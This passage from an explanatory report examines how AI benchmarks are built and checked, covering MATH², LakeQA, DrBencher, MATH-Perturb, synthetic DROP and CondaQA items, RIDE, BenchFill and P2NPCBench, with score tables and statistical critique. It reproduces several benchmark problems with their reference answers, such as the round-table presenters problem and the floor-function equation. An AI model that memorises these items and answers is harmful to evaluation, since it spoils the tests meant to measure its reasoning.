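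Some models deviate from this pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 63.41% on MATH², more than 10 points above the square of its MATH score, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.5 points below the square of its MATH score, which chance could more easily explain. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score, 76.19%. Current models would probably answer nearly all the valid questions correctly, since GPT-6 Astra solves almost all of the much harder problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4.

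### Did the human edits make MATH² harder?

Shah and colleagues also compare scores on questions that annotators modified with scores on the rest. They report 130 of the 210 items as modified, but this total counts changes to either the question or its solution. Annotators edited 59 questions and 97 solutions, so 26 items had edits to both and 71 had only an edited solution.

The reported percentages fit about 60 modified questions and 149 others. For example, 50.00% is 30 out of 60, and 65.10% is 97 out of 149. The comparison therefore almost certainly counts an item as modified only if the question itself was edited, and as unmodified if only the solution was corrected.

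| Model | Modified | Unmodified | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.00% | 65.10% | 15.1 | 0.3 to 29.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30.00% | 57.72% | 27.7 | 13.7 to 41.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.00% | 42.95% | 8.0 | −6.5 to 22.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.00% | 69.13% | 14.1 | −0.5 to 28.7 |

The intervals, calculated from the group sizes, are wide. Only GPT-4 Turbo's difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. All four models did worse on the modified questions, but these results aren't independent because the models answered the same questions.

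The two groups also contain different questions, so the comparison isn't a before-and-after test. Annotators chose which drafts to edit, and the choice could bias the result either way. If they mostly edited drafts that were too easy, the edits added more difficulty than the table suggests. If they mostly repaired confusing drafts on hard topics, those questions might have had low scores anyway. Some edits only fixed typing errors or removed an ambiguity, which should raise scores.

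GPT-4 Turbo's difference may also be large because it drafted more than half of the final questions. Where annotators changed neither the question nor the solution, the reference answer is the model's own, so it had already solved those questions at least once. It would lose this advantage if an edit changed the answer.

Composition can't explain the difference, since both groups are supposed to combine two skills. For three of the four models, the unmodified questions were easier than Level 5, the hardest level of MATH. GPT-4o scored 65.10% on them and 58.09% on Level 5. The modified questions were harder than Level 5 for all four models. This fits the idea that edits like the change to 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷ added another kind of difficulty, but only a paired comparison with the 59 original drafts could confirm it.

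### Chains with unnecessary steps

Questions that combine facts can have the same fault as the garden problem. HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, has about 113,000 questions that people wrote mostly from pairs of linked Wikipedia passages. As Mavi and colleagues recount, other researchers gave people ten passages per question, including the two that were supposed to be necessary. People scored 87.4 out of 100, and they still scored 82.1 when one of those two was missing. In a manual analysis, only 27% of the questions needed more than one step.

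A shortcut can arise in several ways. The question "Who was president of the United States when the Second World War began?" is meant to require finding the year and then checking a list of presidents, but many pages mention Franklin D. Roosevelt and the start of the war in the same sentence. The time-zone question about the capital of the country that hosted the 1998 Winter Olympics also has an unnecessary step. Japan has only one time zone, so an answerer who identifies the country can answer 8 p.m. without identifying the capital.

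Mavi and colleagues collected the checks that dataset makers use to catch multi-step questions that can be answered from a single source. The writer submits the chain of reasoning with the question. Other annotators then try to answer it from one source alone. If the annotators succeed, the makers can reject the question.

### Chaining documents by hand: LakeQA

For *LAKEQA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to build much longer chains. An AI agent must search about 40 million files from Wikipedia and Data.gov, the US government's open-data site, to answer each question. The benchmark's 1,007 questions average 13 source documents each.

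An annotator writes a small question about one document, then looks for another document and writes a question that needs the previous answer. In one chain, the solver first identifies the neighbourhoods that border Clinton Hill in Brooklyn. They then find the elementary schools in those neighbourhoods, keep the ones that had small classes between 2008 and 2011, and work out which of these had the fewest violent incidents.

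The annotator then rewrites the chain as one natural question and removes clues to the sources. For instance, the file name "vadir-incidents" becomes "violent incidents in New York City public schools". Two undergraduates check every link, a third checks that the rewritten question has the same meaning, and a doctoral student makes sure that the evidence leads to only one answer.

Long chains need this much checking because each added link raises the chance of a fault, just as it raises the chance of a model error. If each link has a 98% chance of being correct and unambiguous, a chain of eight has an 85% chance of being sound and a chain of 13 has a 77% chance. For example, sources may disagree about which neighbourhoods border Clinton Hill, and a different list could lead to a different school.

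Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the full benchmark, answering 32.87% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.2 answered 18.37%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.93% on a subset of 135 questions. All three models date from late 2025. Scores fell sharply as the number of documents rose.

Wang and colleagues conclude that finding documents is the main obstacle. That is clearly true of GPT-5.2, which opened none of the required files in 87 of its 111 failures on the subset. It is less clear for Sonnet, which used at least one required file in 49 of its 90 failures, though it may have missed others.

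Some of the chains may also take fewer steps to answer than the number of documents the annotators listed suggests. DeepSeek-R1 answered 15.99% of the full set correctly, although on average it opened fewer than 1% of the listed documents. Sonnet opened 13% of them. The models may have remembered some answers, guessed, or found the same facts elsewhere.

The annotators wrote these questions from scratch, so there are no seed questions to compare them with. But they recorded the small question and answer for each link in the chain. Testing models on the links separately would show how much of the difficulty comes from combining the links and how much from a few hard ones.

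### When a machine joins the facts: DrBencher

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) automates the process. A program picks an entity from Wikidata or a specialist database and calculates an answer from its recorded properties, such as the air pressure at a mountain's summit from its height. A language model then writes a question that describes the entity through several clues, without naming it, and asks for the calculated value. The model being tested has to identify the entity, find the right numbers and apply a formula.

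The finished set had 354 questions. Human reviewers judged 268 of them valid, or 75.7%. The other 86 had these faults:

| Fault | Questions | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or incorrect data | 30 | Company figures that change every quarter |
| Description not unique | 24 | The clues don't single out one entity |
| Invention by the model | 19 | "Found in" an organism became "produced by" it |
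| Wrong entity | 9 | The clues don't lead to the entity in the reference answer |
| Property attached to the wrong entity | 4 | A mountain pass described with the borders of its mountain range |

The last fault occurs only in chains. Wikidata records that the Nufenen Pass is in the Lepontine Alps, and that the Lepontine Alps border the Uri Alps. The model left out the middle link and wrote that the pass itself borders the Uri Alps, which is false even though both recorded facts are correct. An annotator who shortens a chain to make it read naturally could easily make the same mistake.

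The 75.7% figure is also less certain than it looks. Two reviewers judged 159 of the questions independently and agreed on 76.1% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.30, well below the usual minimum of 0.667. They mostly disagreed about whether a clue was invented or whether a description was ambiguous. The first author then reviewed all the judgements and made the final decisions.

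The model screen removed questions that the drafting model answered correctly in at least half of its attempts. This probably increased the share of faulty questions, because questions with wrong reference answers tend to pass such a screen, as they could in CulturALL. For example, if 10 of 100 drafts are faulty and the screen removes 54 of the 90 valid ones but none of the faulty ones, the share of faulty questions rises from 10% to 22%.

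On the 268 valid questions, Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model, identified the entity 86.1% of the time but got the final answer right only 20.1% of the time. In most of its failures, it used an incorrect or approximate number, apparently from memory, when most answers had to be within 2% of the reference. Arithmetic mistakes accounted for 15% of its failures. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about its ability to combine skills or to search, even though the benchmark was designed to test search.

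Opus scored 28.2% on questions about one property of an entity and 14.2% on questions about two. If finding each property were an independent step with the same chance of success, the second score would have been about 8%. These scores therefore show no sign that combining two properties added difficulty beyond that of finding each one, although the two groups contain different questions. The subject mattered at least as much as the number of parts. Among the simplest questions, the six models tested averaged 37.5% on history and 6.0% on finance.

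Lee and colleagues suggest searching Wikidata for other entities that fit the clues, and recalculating each answer from current data. These checks would catch many of the non-unique descriptions and outdated answers. The error about the Nufenen Pass needs a different check, in which someone confirms that each statement in the question is about the same thing as the database entry it came from.

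## Small edits that defeat the familiar solution, tested against harmless edits: MATH-Perturb

The MATH² edits lack a paired comparison, but *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes one. Human annotators edited each of 279 MATH problems twice, once so that the usual solution fails and once, as a control, so that it still works. The study then tested 18 models on all three versions of each problem.

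### Two edits of every problem

The seed items come from Level 5, the hardest level of MATH. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds edited them under these rules:

1. For the harmless edit, change something inessential, so that the same method still solves the problem. Most of these edits only change numbers.
2. For the hard edit, change something essential, so that the same method fails and the problem needs a harder one.
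3. In both cases, change as little of the text as possible, and make sure the new answer differs from the old one.

The edits are small, so each edited problem still looks like its original. When Huang and colleagues used a text-similarity measure to rank the 279 originals against each edited problem, the right one nearly always came first, even for the hard edits. A model that learned the original in training is therefore likely to connect the two. Because the edited problem must have a different answer, a model can't score by repeating the old one, and researchers can count how often models do so.

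The hard edits vary more than the harmless ones. Some raise the degree of a polynomial, which makes it harder to factor. Others make a number so large that nobody could check every case by hand, or remove a condition, such as symmetry, that allowed a shortcut.

### Three presenters at a round table

In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 ways to choose three people. Ten of these groups are consecutive, one for each possible middle person, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

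An invented harmless edit would seat eleven people instead. The same method gives 11/165, or 1/15.

In the hard edit, the three people present in a specific order. The first and second presenters must have been sitting next to each other, and so must the second and third. The order now matters:

1. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose a first, second and third presenter.
2. The second presenter has to be the one in the middle, and there are ten choices for that person.
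3. Either neighbour can go first, and the other then goes third, which gives 10 × 2 = 20 suitable orders.
4. The probability is 20/720, or 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, correctly reasoned that the three must be sitting together, but answered 1/12 because it didn't account for the order in which they present. Three people can present in six orders, and only two put the middle person second. Claude solved the problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute three of the ten failures to this mistake.

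The old solution is still useful here, since dividing 1/12 by three gives the new answer. Another hard edit is also close to its original. The original asks for every whole number *n* that satisfies

$$\lfloor n^2/4 \rfloor - \lfloor n/2 \rfloor^2 = 2$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The solution treats even and odd numbers separately and finds only *n* = 5. The edited version replaces the 4 and the 2 with 9 and 3, and asks for the smallest *n*. Sorting numbers by their remainder when divided by 3 gives 10 and 13, so the answer is 10. This is the old method with one more case. Whether an edit really defeats the old method is a matter of judgement, and some of the hard edits only extend it.

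### Checking the answers

Each annotator double-checked their own work, and another annotator independently checked every answer. Huang and colleagues then reviewed by hand every problem where o1-mini disagreed with the reference answer, and confirmed that the reference answer was correct. Based on o1-mini's reported scores, there were 60 such problems among the hard edits and 14 among the harmless ones.

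This should catch most wrong reference answers, but not those where the model and the annotator made the same mistake. For example, both might keep an assumption from the original problem that the edit removed, which is an easy mistake for an annotator working from the old solution. A question with a correct reference answer can also have more than one reasonable reading, and the paper reports no human baseline that could have checked for this.

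### Scores before and after

All 18 models scored lower on the hard edits than on the originals. These are the results for four models of 2024, out of 279 problems:

| Model | Originals | Harmless edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 263 (94.27%) | 265 (94.98%) | 219 (78.49%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 258 (92.47%) | 254 (91.04%) | 218 (78.14%) |
| GPT-4o | 187 (67.03%) | 173 (62.01%) | 110 (39.43%) |
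| Llama-3.1-8B | 102 (36.56%) | 88 (31.54%) | 28 (10.04%) |

O1-mini solved 46 fewer problems after the hard edits than after the harmless ones, a drop of 16.5 percentage points. The paper doesn't give full item-by-item results, but even under the least favourable assumption about which answers changed, the 95% interval for the drop is about 11 to 22 points.

GPT-4o lost more points than o1-mini, 22.6, but its errors rose by about 60%, from 106 to 169, while o1-mini's more than quadrupled, from 14 to 60. GPT-4o's larger point loss therefore doesn't mean the hard edits affected it more.

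### What the harmless edits rule out

After the harmless edits, o1-mini solved two more problems than before, so its drop on the hard edits was not mainly caused by sensitivity to any change. GPT-4o solved 77 fewer problems after the hard edits, but it also solved 14 fewer after the harmless ones, so comparing the hard edits only with the originals would overstate the effect of the new mathematics.

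The harmless edits also help detect memorised problems. MATH has one part for training models and another for testing them, and Huang and colleagues took seed problems from both. Each cell in the table below gives the number of problems solved in the original, harmless and hard versions, calculated from the percentages they report for each part. The table also adds MetaMath-13B, a 2023 model whose developers trained it partly on reworded problems from the training part.

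| Model | 164 training problems | 115 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 154 → 153 → 130 | 109 → 112 → 89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 152 → 144 → 127 | 106 → 110 → 91 |
| GPT-4o | 113 → 100 → 62 | 74 → 73 → 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 → 58 → 18 | 28 → 30 → 10 |
| MetaMath-13B | 53 → 12 → 8 | 6 → 9 → 8 |

MetaMath solved 53 of the original training problems but only 12 after harmless edits, which left the method unchanged, so it had probably memorised most of those 53. After the same edits, GPT-4o and Llama solved 13 and 16 fewer training problems, but their scores on the test problems barely fell. Without the harmless edits for comparison, readers would have blamed the hard edits for drops that came from memorised answers.

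The further drop from harmless to hard edits, however, was smaller on the training problems than on the test problems. For o1-mini it was 14 points against 20, and Gemini's results show the same pattern. If these models were failing mainly because they had memorised the solutions to these particular problems, the drop should be larger on the training problems. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because the test problems have been public since 2021. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, correctly answered 25.2% of a sample of 500 MATH problems given only the first 60% of each question. Contest problems also resemble one another, so a model can learn a standard method without having seen the exact problem.

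In another experiment, Huang and colleagues showed each model the original problem and its solution before asking the edited one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then solved 232 of the harmless edits, up from 163, and 138 of the hard ones, up from 108. The old solution helped much more with the harmless edits, where it was meant to be useful, which suggests that both kinds of edit worked as the annotators intended.

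### Harder mathematics or misapplied memory?

The hard edits make the mathematics harder and also make the problem look like one with a different solution. The harmless edits don't separate these effects, because they leave the mathematics about as hard as it was. A model could fail a hard edit by wrongly applying the old method, or by correctly abandoning it but not finding another that works.

A model may also have solved the original problem by recalling a method it could not have worked out. When an edit makes that method fail, the model can no longer rely on recall, even if nothing misleads it. Familiar wording can raise scores on original problems in the same way. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), automatic rewriting lowered average accuracy on one class of fairly easy computing problems from 86.0% to 56.4%. Some of the largest drops were on problems that had lost their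 textbook phrasing.

Huang and colleagues read wrong answers to look for cases where a model had kept an assumption from the original problem or reused its solution method without checking that it still applied. After inspecting 20 errors, they estimated that this kind of memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

If Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each model, those percentages represent eight cases for o1-mini and five for Claude. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 22% to 61% for o1-mini and from 11% to 47% for Claude. O1-mini failed 56 hard edits after solving the original or the harmless version. Memorised methods could therefore explain about 12 to 34 of those failures, assuming the inspected errors were typical. Chance could easily produce a difference of three cases between the models, so the sample is much too small to support their suggestion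 that these errors become more prominent as models get stronger.

Deciding what caused an error is difficult too. In five of 20 attempts at the problem with the 9 and the 3, o1-mini answered "10 and 13" instead of giving only the smallest value. Huang and colleagues attribute this to memory, because the original asked for all the values. But o1-mini had done the harder mathematics correctly, and someone who had never seen the original could also forget the last part of the question. The wrong answer to the round-table problem is similar, since people new to the problem might also overlook the order. The paper doesn't mention a second reader independently classifying the same errors, which would have shown how often two people agree.

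A simpler measure, which requires no such judgement, is how often a model's wrong answer is the original problem's answer. This was true of nine of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard edits and none of its 14 errors on the harmless ones. For GPT-4o, the counts were 14 of 169 and four of 106. The measure misses errors in which a model applies the old method to the new numbers and gets a new wrong answer, and it includes some coincidences. It still shows that some errors can be traced to the original problem, though for most models these were fewer than a tenth of the errors on the hard edits.

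Huang and colleagues also cite as evidence a test in which they showed o1-mini the original problem and its solution. The model got 24 hard edits right that it had previously got wrong, and 24 wrong that it had previously got right. They attribute the losses to the old solution misleading the model. But some answers would have changed in both directions if they had just asked again, and they don't report a second run without the example to show how many. When they instead showed o1-mini a random solved problem from the same subject, it scored 75.99% on the hard edits, slightly below the 78.49% it got with the original, so the original did no more harm than a random example.

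*MatheMagic* (2025) provides better evidence that models misapply what they know. It changed the rules of arithmetic and asked models to follow the new ones, but they gave the answer from ordinary arithmetic more often than chance could explain. This evidence is better because the researchers knew in advance which wrong answer the habit would produce and could compare its frequency with a chance rate.

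For the hard edits, the two causes could be separated by disguising the problem while keeping the mathematics. An invented version of the round-table problem might read: "Ten cabins stand in a ring around a lake. An inspector visits three different cabins, chosen at random, one after another. What is the probability that the second cabin is next to the first and the third is next to the second?" The answer is still 1/36, but the question no longer looks like the original. If models did better on disguised versions, the resemblance must have been misleading them. If they did equally badly, harder mathematics would be the more likely explanation.

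### The ban on tools

Huang and colleagues tested the models without tools such as a code interpreter because they found that a short search program could solve many of the problems. Such a program can list all 720 orders of presenters and count the suitable ones, or try *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the equation holds.

The ban on code keeps the test focused on mathematical reasoning, but the scores apply only to models working unaided. Allowing code would probably help more with the hard edits than with the harmless ones, because annotators made some problems harder by ruling out a manual search. The drop in scores would be smaller even though the questions were the same. Anyone reusing these problems should state whether the models could run code.

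### How long the edits stayed hard

By the time the MATH-Perturb paper came out in February 2025, a new kind of model had more than made up for the difficulty that twelve PhD students added in the hard edits. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 67% of the original problems. Its o1-mini, released about five weeks later, solved 78% of the hard edits. Unlike GPT-4o, o1-mini writes out long reasoning before it answers.

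Nobody appears to have published scores on the hard edits for the leading models of late 2025 or 2026. The newest models mentioned on Huang and colleagues' project page are from early 2025. The only 2026 results that turned up are for weaker open models, some of which are 2024 models with further training. The best of these models scored 56.3% on the hard edits as of February 2026, according to Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard* (2026), a page that collects published scores. It scored 72.8% on the harmless edits, according to Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-simple* (2026). Its 16.5-point gap matches o1-mini's. A version of Qwen2.5 scored 62.4% on the harmless edits and 35.1% on the hard ones, so the hard edits still lower scores substantially for models of this strength.

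For the best models, the gap has probably almost closed. The testing company Vals AI stopped running new models on a 500-problem sample of MATH because scores had saturated, and its *MATH 500* (2026) page lists Gemini 3 Pro first, at 96.40%. That is weak evidence about edited problems, but the same generation of models also does very well on harder tests. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on AIME, a demanding American competition. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the best models had also reached about 90% on the much harder FrontierMath by the summer of 2026.

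If the gap has closed, the hard edits no longer help to rank the leading models, and the few problems those models still miss are the first ones to check for faults. The edits were useful for perhaps a year or so for testing the strongest models, and they stay useful longer for small ones. Applying the same method to harder seed problems could keep it useful for longer. *RIDE* (2025) automatically rewrote recent contest problems and still lowered GPT-5's score.

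Even a score of 100% on the hard edits wouldn't prove that models now check whether a familiar method applies. The edited problems have been public since 2025, so newer models may have learned them and their answers. Making harmless edits to the hard versions would help test for this. For example, seating eleven people at the table instead of ten changes the answer to the presenters' problem from 1/36 to 1/45. A model that still answers 1/36 has probably memorised the edited problem, while one that solves both versions has at least learned the new method.

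## Human edits compared with model-written ones: DROP and CondaQA

MATH-Perturb needed twelve PhD students to edit 279 problems twice. A language model can write that many edits in minutes, so benchmark makers increasingly use one instead. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested what a benchmark loses when a model writes the items. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, recreate parts of DROP and CondaQA, two human-written reading-comprehension datasets. Researchers rated GPT-4 Turbo's items about as highly as the human ones, but most models scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's. Part of that gap may come from how the study chose its items.

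### Contrast sets

Both datasets contain questions about Wikipedia passages. DROP (2019) tests reasoning about quantities, and CondaQA (2022) tests reasoning about negation. Both have *contrast sets*, which are groups of items that differ slightly but have different answers. A model passes a group only if it answers every item correctly, and the share of groups it passes is its *consistency*. A model that relies on a superficial cue may get one item right but will probably miss another.

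In DROP, a compositional edit adds a step to the question. For example, one passage lists auction prices for paintings by Jean-Michel Basquiat. The original question is how much more the painting sold in 2007 fetched than the one sold in 2008, and the answer is $14,600,000 − $13,522,500 = $1,077,500. The edited question is how much more a painting sold in 2016 fetched than those two combined, and the answer is $57,300,000 − $28,122,500 = $29,177,500.

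In CondaQA, a negation-scope edit changes what a negative expression applies to. In one passage, a man named Parsons loses nearly all his possessions in a fire, "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile". In the edited passage, the fire destroys the guitar too, and the automobile is the only exception. The answer to "Was Parsons able to use his guitar after the fire?" changes from yes to no.

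Of the two other CondaQA edits, one rewords the negation, for example from "rarely heard" to "seldom heard", and the other removes it. A full bundle is one question asked about the original passage and all three edited ones. Of these edits, only the compositional one is meant to make a question harder by itself. A question may be no harder after a scope edit, and the challenge is to answer it correctly for both the original and edited passages.

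### Prompting GPT-4 Turbo

The instructions for human annotators made poor prompts. With CondaQA's instructions for writing questions, one of the three researchers judged only 4 of 16 outputs valid. Gill and colleagues then broke the task into smaller steps, had the model write eight questions per passage, and used further model calls to filter them.

In the final samples of 100 or more, 88.7% of the DROP questions and 72.8% of the CondaQA questions were valid, as were 88.6% of the scope edits but only 65.0% of the compositional edits. In the last small tests, the prompt for DROP questions had scored 16 out of 16, and the prompt for compositional edits had scored 13 out of 16 (81%). A drop like this is to be expected when the best of several prompts is chosen using only 16 examples.

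Some of the invalid compositional edits made a question longer without adding a step. One question asks how many field goals Cairo Santos made in a football game. The model's edit adds "if the total number of field goals in the game was 5". The answerer still only has to count Santos's three field goals, so the added detail is just a distraction.

### What researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues then showed 16 language-technology researchers and doctoral students pairs of items, one human and one model-written, in random order. The participants chose the one that better met the guidelines. These are the results as counts, worked out from the reported percentages:

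| Kind of item | Model's better | Human's better | Equally good | Equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 11 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 10 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| CondaQA scope edits | 12 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| CondaQA edits removing the negation | 9 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| DROP questions | 8 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| DROP compositional edits | 6 | 11 | 14 | 1 |

The count of nine wins for edits removing the negation depends on treating the paper's printed 20.0% as a misprint, because with that figure the row adds up to only 91%.

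Participants rated the model's item as good as the human one or better in 122 of 188 comparisons. They rated the model's item better 56 times and the human one better 50 times. People did clearly better only on compositional edits, the only kind meant to add difficulty. Participants also judged each item's validity separately, and accepted 141 of the model's items and 137 of the human ones.

Gill and colleagues report a stronger preference for the model's edits among items where both the participant and the researcher on the team had accepted the model's version. Among these items, the model's version was preferred 11 to 4 for scope edits. But this comparison favours the model because it drops the model's bad items and keeps all the bad human ones.

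They explain the ratings by saying that the model's edits were simpler and kept closer to the guidelines, which human annotators interpreted more freely. In CondaQA, the human-written questions averaged 27 words and the model's averaged 18. For a passage about manatees' teeth, a person asked whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee, and the model asked whether a canine tooth could.

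### What models scored

Five models answered both versions. The table gives single-run scores from an earlier version of the paper, listing the human-written items before the model-written ones. The scores for single DROP questions include partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer.

| Model | DROP, single questions | DROP, question and compositional edit | CondaQA, single questions | CondaQA, full bundle |
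|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 → 81.8 | 28.0% → 56.0% | 76.7% → 79.7% | 39.5% → 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 → 84.8 | 34.0% → 60.0% | 69.8% → 84.1% | 37.2% → 47.7% |
| o3-mini | 74.3 → 90.9 | 60.0% → 76.0% | 72.4% → 83.1% | 41.9% → 52.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 → 74.6 | 28.0% → 30.0% | 81.0% → 81.4% | 51.2% → 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 → 75.8 | 22.0% → 44.0% | 70.7% → 76.3% | 39.5% → 38.6% |

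In the October 2025 version, which averages five runs, GPT-4 Turbo's consistency on compositional DROP edits is 30.4% on the human items and 58.8% on its own, almost the same gap as the 28 points in the table. With about 50 pairs in each set, the 95% interval for a 28-point gap is about 9 to 47 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. GPT-4 Turbo might have had an advantage on items it wrote itself, but three of the other four models also scored 16 to 26 points higher on those items than on the human ones.

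The CondaQA results are weaker. Llama scored lower on the model-written bundles than on the human ones, and Qwen scored very slightly lower. There were only 43 human bundles and 44 model-written ones, so chance could produce any of the differences in the last column.

The small samples also make the changes in ranking hard to interpret. On full CondaQA bundles, Llama fell from first on the human-written version to last on the model-written one, while GPT-4o rose from last to second. Gill and colleagues conclude that model-written benchmarks can't reliably replace human ones even for ranking models. But only six bundles separated first from last on the human-written version, and on compositional DROP edits the top three models kept the same order.

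### Does the choice of items explain the gap?

Gill and colleagues applied two filters to the model-written items. One of the researchers removed the invalid items. Three paid annotators then answered each remaining question, and it was kept only if at least two of them agreed. The paper doesn't report applying either filter to the human-written items. Their creators had done their own checks, but some ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys may have remained, which would lower scores only on the human-written items.

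On CondaQA, this could account for the whole gap. People get 81.6% of the full bundles in the original dataset right. If the other 18.4% are faulty and GPT-4 Turbo fails all of them, removing them would raise its score on the human bundles from 39.5% to 48.4%, above its 45.5% on the model-written ones. This is an upper estimate, because some of those human errors must have been slips rather than signs of a faulty item.

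On DROP, the filters can't explain much of GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 28% to 56%. Half of the human pairs would have to be faulty for faults alone to explain it. People score 96.4 on the single questions, so few of those can be faulty.

The DROP comparison has a different problem, because its human questions were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 other human-written questions from the same dataset, which is close to its 84.8 on the model-written questions. The human sample contained only questions that had a compositional edit, and the researchers who wrote those edits may have picked harder questions to begin with. Gill and colleagues ruled out numerical answers, which get no partial credit, as the cause because the model-written set had even more of them.

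The harder questions also lower consistency, since a model has to get both the question and its edit right. Dividing consistency by the single-question score roughly estimates how often GPT-4 Turbo got the edited question right when it got the original right. The result is 47% for the human pairs and 68% for the model-written ones. The human compositional edits still look harder, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

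A fairer comparison would have people and a model edit the same seed items, then apply the same filters to both sets of edits.

### Training a model to write harder questions

Gill and colleagues designed their prompts for validity, not difficulty, and point out that their filters may have made the items easier. Newer methods aim at difficulty directly. *RIDE* trains a rewriter in three steps:

1. Thirty-five models answer 2,000 hard mathematics questions, and item response theory turns their results into a difficulty estimate for each question.
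2. A small neural network learns from these estimates to tell which of two questions is harder.
3. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, practises rewriting questions. It earns a reward when the network rates the rewrite harder than the original, and another when GPT-5-mini judges the rewrite correct.

The trained rewriter then edited 30 problems from the AIME competition and 40 from the easier AMC. GPT-5 removed faulty rewrites, and people checked the rest. *RIDE* reports an average drop of 21.73%, measured relative to each model's original score. Llama 4 Scout went from solving nine AIME problems to solving one, a drop of 88.9%. GPT-5 went from 28 to 26 and still solved all 40 AMC problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no lower on either set. The rewriting therefore added little difficulty for the best models of 2025.

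The trained rewriter also produced many faulty questions. In a separate test, GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of its questions correct, compared with 40.0% before training. These percentages fit a sample of 40, so the improvement would be a single question. The benchmark's validity depended mostly on the filter and the human check.

The paper's main example shows why a lower score needn't mean harder mathematics. The original question is about a bag of 100 different marbles. "With replacement", someone picks ten at a time, and the question is how many picks give a 95% chance of having seen them all. The reference answer, 76, is right if each marble goes back before the next comes out. If the ten come out together, the answer is 72. The rewrite settles on the second reading, raises the target to 99% and names the approximation to use:

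$$100\,e^{-n/10} \le 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 92.1$$

The answer is 93. The new version is clearer and specifies which method to use, so it may well be easier for a person.

*RIDE* makes a similar distinction, describing its difficulty as a property of how models respond rather than how hard people would find the question. Models also did significantly worse on rewrites that changed only the wording, the numbers or irrelevant details, which is evidence that they are sensitive to changes rather than that the questions became harder.

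### Aiming at a chosen difficulty

Sun and colleagues' method, BenchFill, aims for the middle of a gap in a benchmark's range of difficulty rather than for the hardest possible questions. In each round, a language model rewrites four existing questions four times each. Twelve models then answer the rewrites, and the results show how hard each one is. The rewrites closest to the target difficulty become the starting points for the next round, for up to eight rounds.

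For 24 gaps in eight benchmarks, the final questions missed their targets by an average of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same number of rewrites but without this feedback, they missed by 0.048. Most human editors, apparently including CulturALL's annotators, lack such feedback.

Some rewrites are easier than the original questions. One AIME problem divides a disk into quarters with two diameters, adds 25 random lines that each join two different quarters, and asks for the expected number of regions. The rewrite has one diameter and eight random lines that each join the two halves. Any two of these lines have an even chance of crossing, which makes the calculation much simpler. The estimated difficulty fell from 0.750 to 0.674, very close to the target of 0.671.

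At least three experts reviewed each of the 24 selected questions and accepted them all without changes. GPT-5.4 had earlier rejected one candidate because its reference answer was wrong. This record is far better than that of *RIDE*'s rewriter, but many of the edits are modest, such as giving a chessboard nine rows instead of eight. With only 24 questions, the true share of faulty ones could still be as high as 14%.

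### Harder, or only disguised?

A rewriter can lower scores by hiding what a question is about. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026) tested this with programming problems, including colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. With two colours this is easy, because colouring one point determines the colour of every point connected to it. With three colours it is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large network. The benchmark, P2NPCBench, pairs 12 NP-complete problems with related easy problems from the class P.

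Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem until four other models failed it or ten rounds had passed. It removed textbook wording, invented new settings and stated limits indirectly. It also made easy problems seem to need advanced methods. Automatic checks confirmed that the original solution still gave the right outputs.

Three undergraduates who compete in programming contests compared 480 of the rewrites with their originals. By majority vote, they found that 20 rewrites (4.2%) had changed the task or introduced an error, and these were then removed. If the unchecked rewrites have the same error rate, about 70 of the benchmark's 2,114 statements are still faulty. That is too few to explain the drop in scores. Across 12 models, average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete problems, and by even more on the easy ones.

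The same program solves both versions, so the rewriting can't have made the computation harder. It requires solvers to recognise a known problem in an unfamiliar description. This difficulty isn't necessarily spurious, because programmers have to do the same when a customer describes what they need. But a benchmark maker who reports that models are worse at colouring networks would be misreading the result.

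The undergraduates judged whether each rewrite was faithful and how far its wording had moved from the original. They didn't solve both versions, so there is no human baseline to show whether the disguise also makes the problems harder for people. The rewrites are also long, averaging 378 words. A control edit of the same length that kept the textbook name would show how much of the drop comes from the extra reading. About a fifth of the failed tests on NP-complete problems came from malformed or cut-off code, which has little to do with understanding the problem.

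### Wrong answers on harder problems

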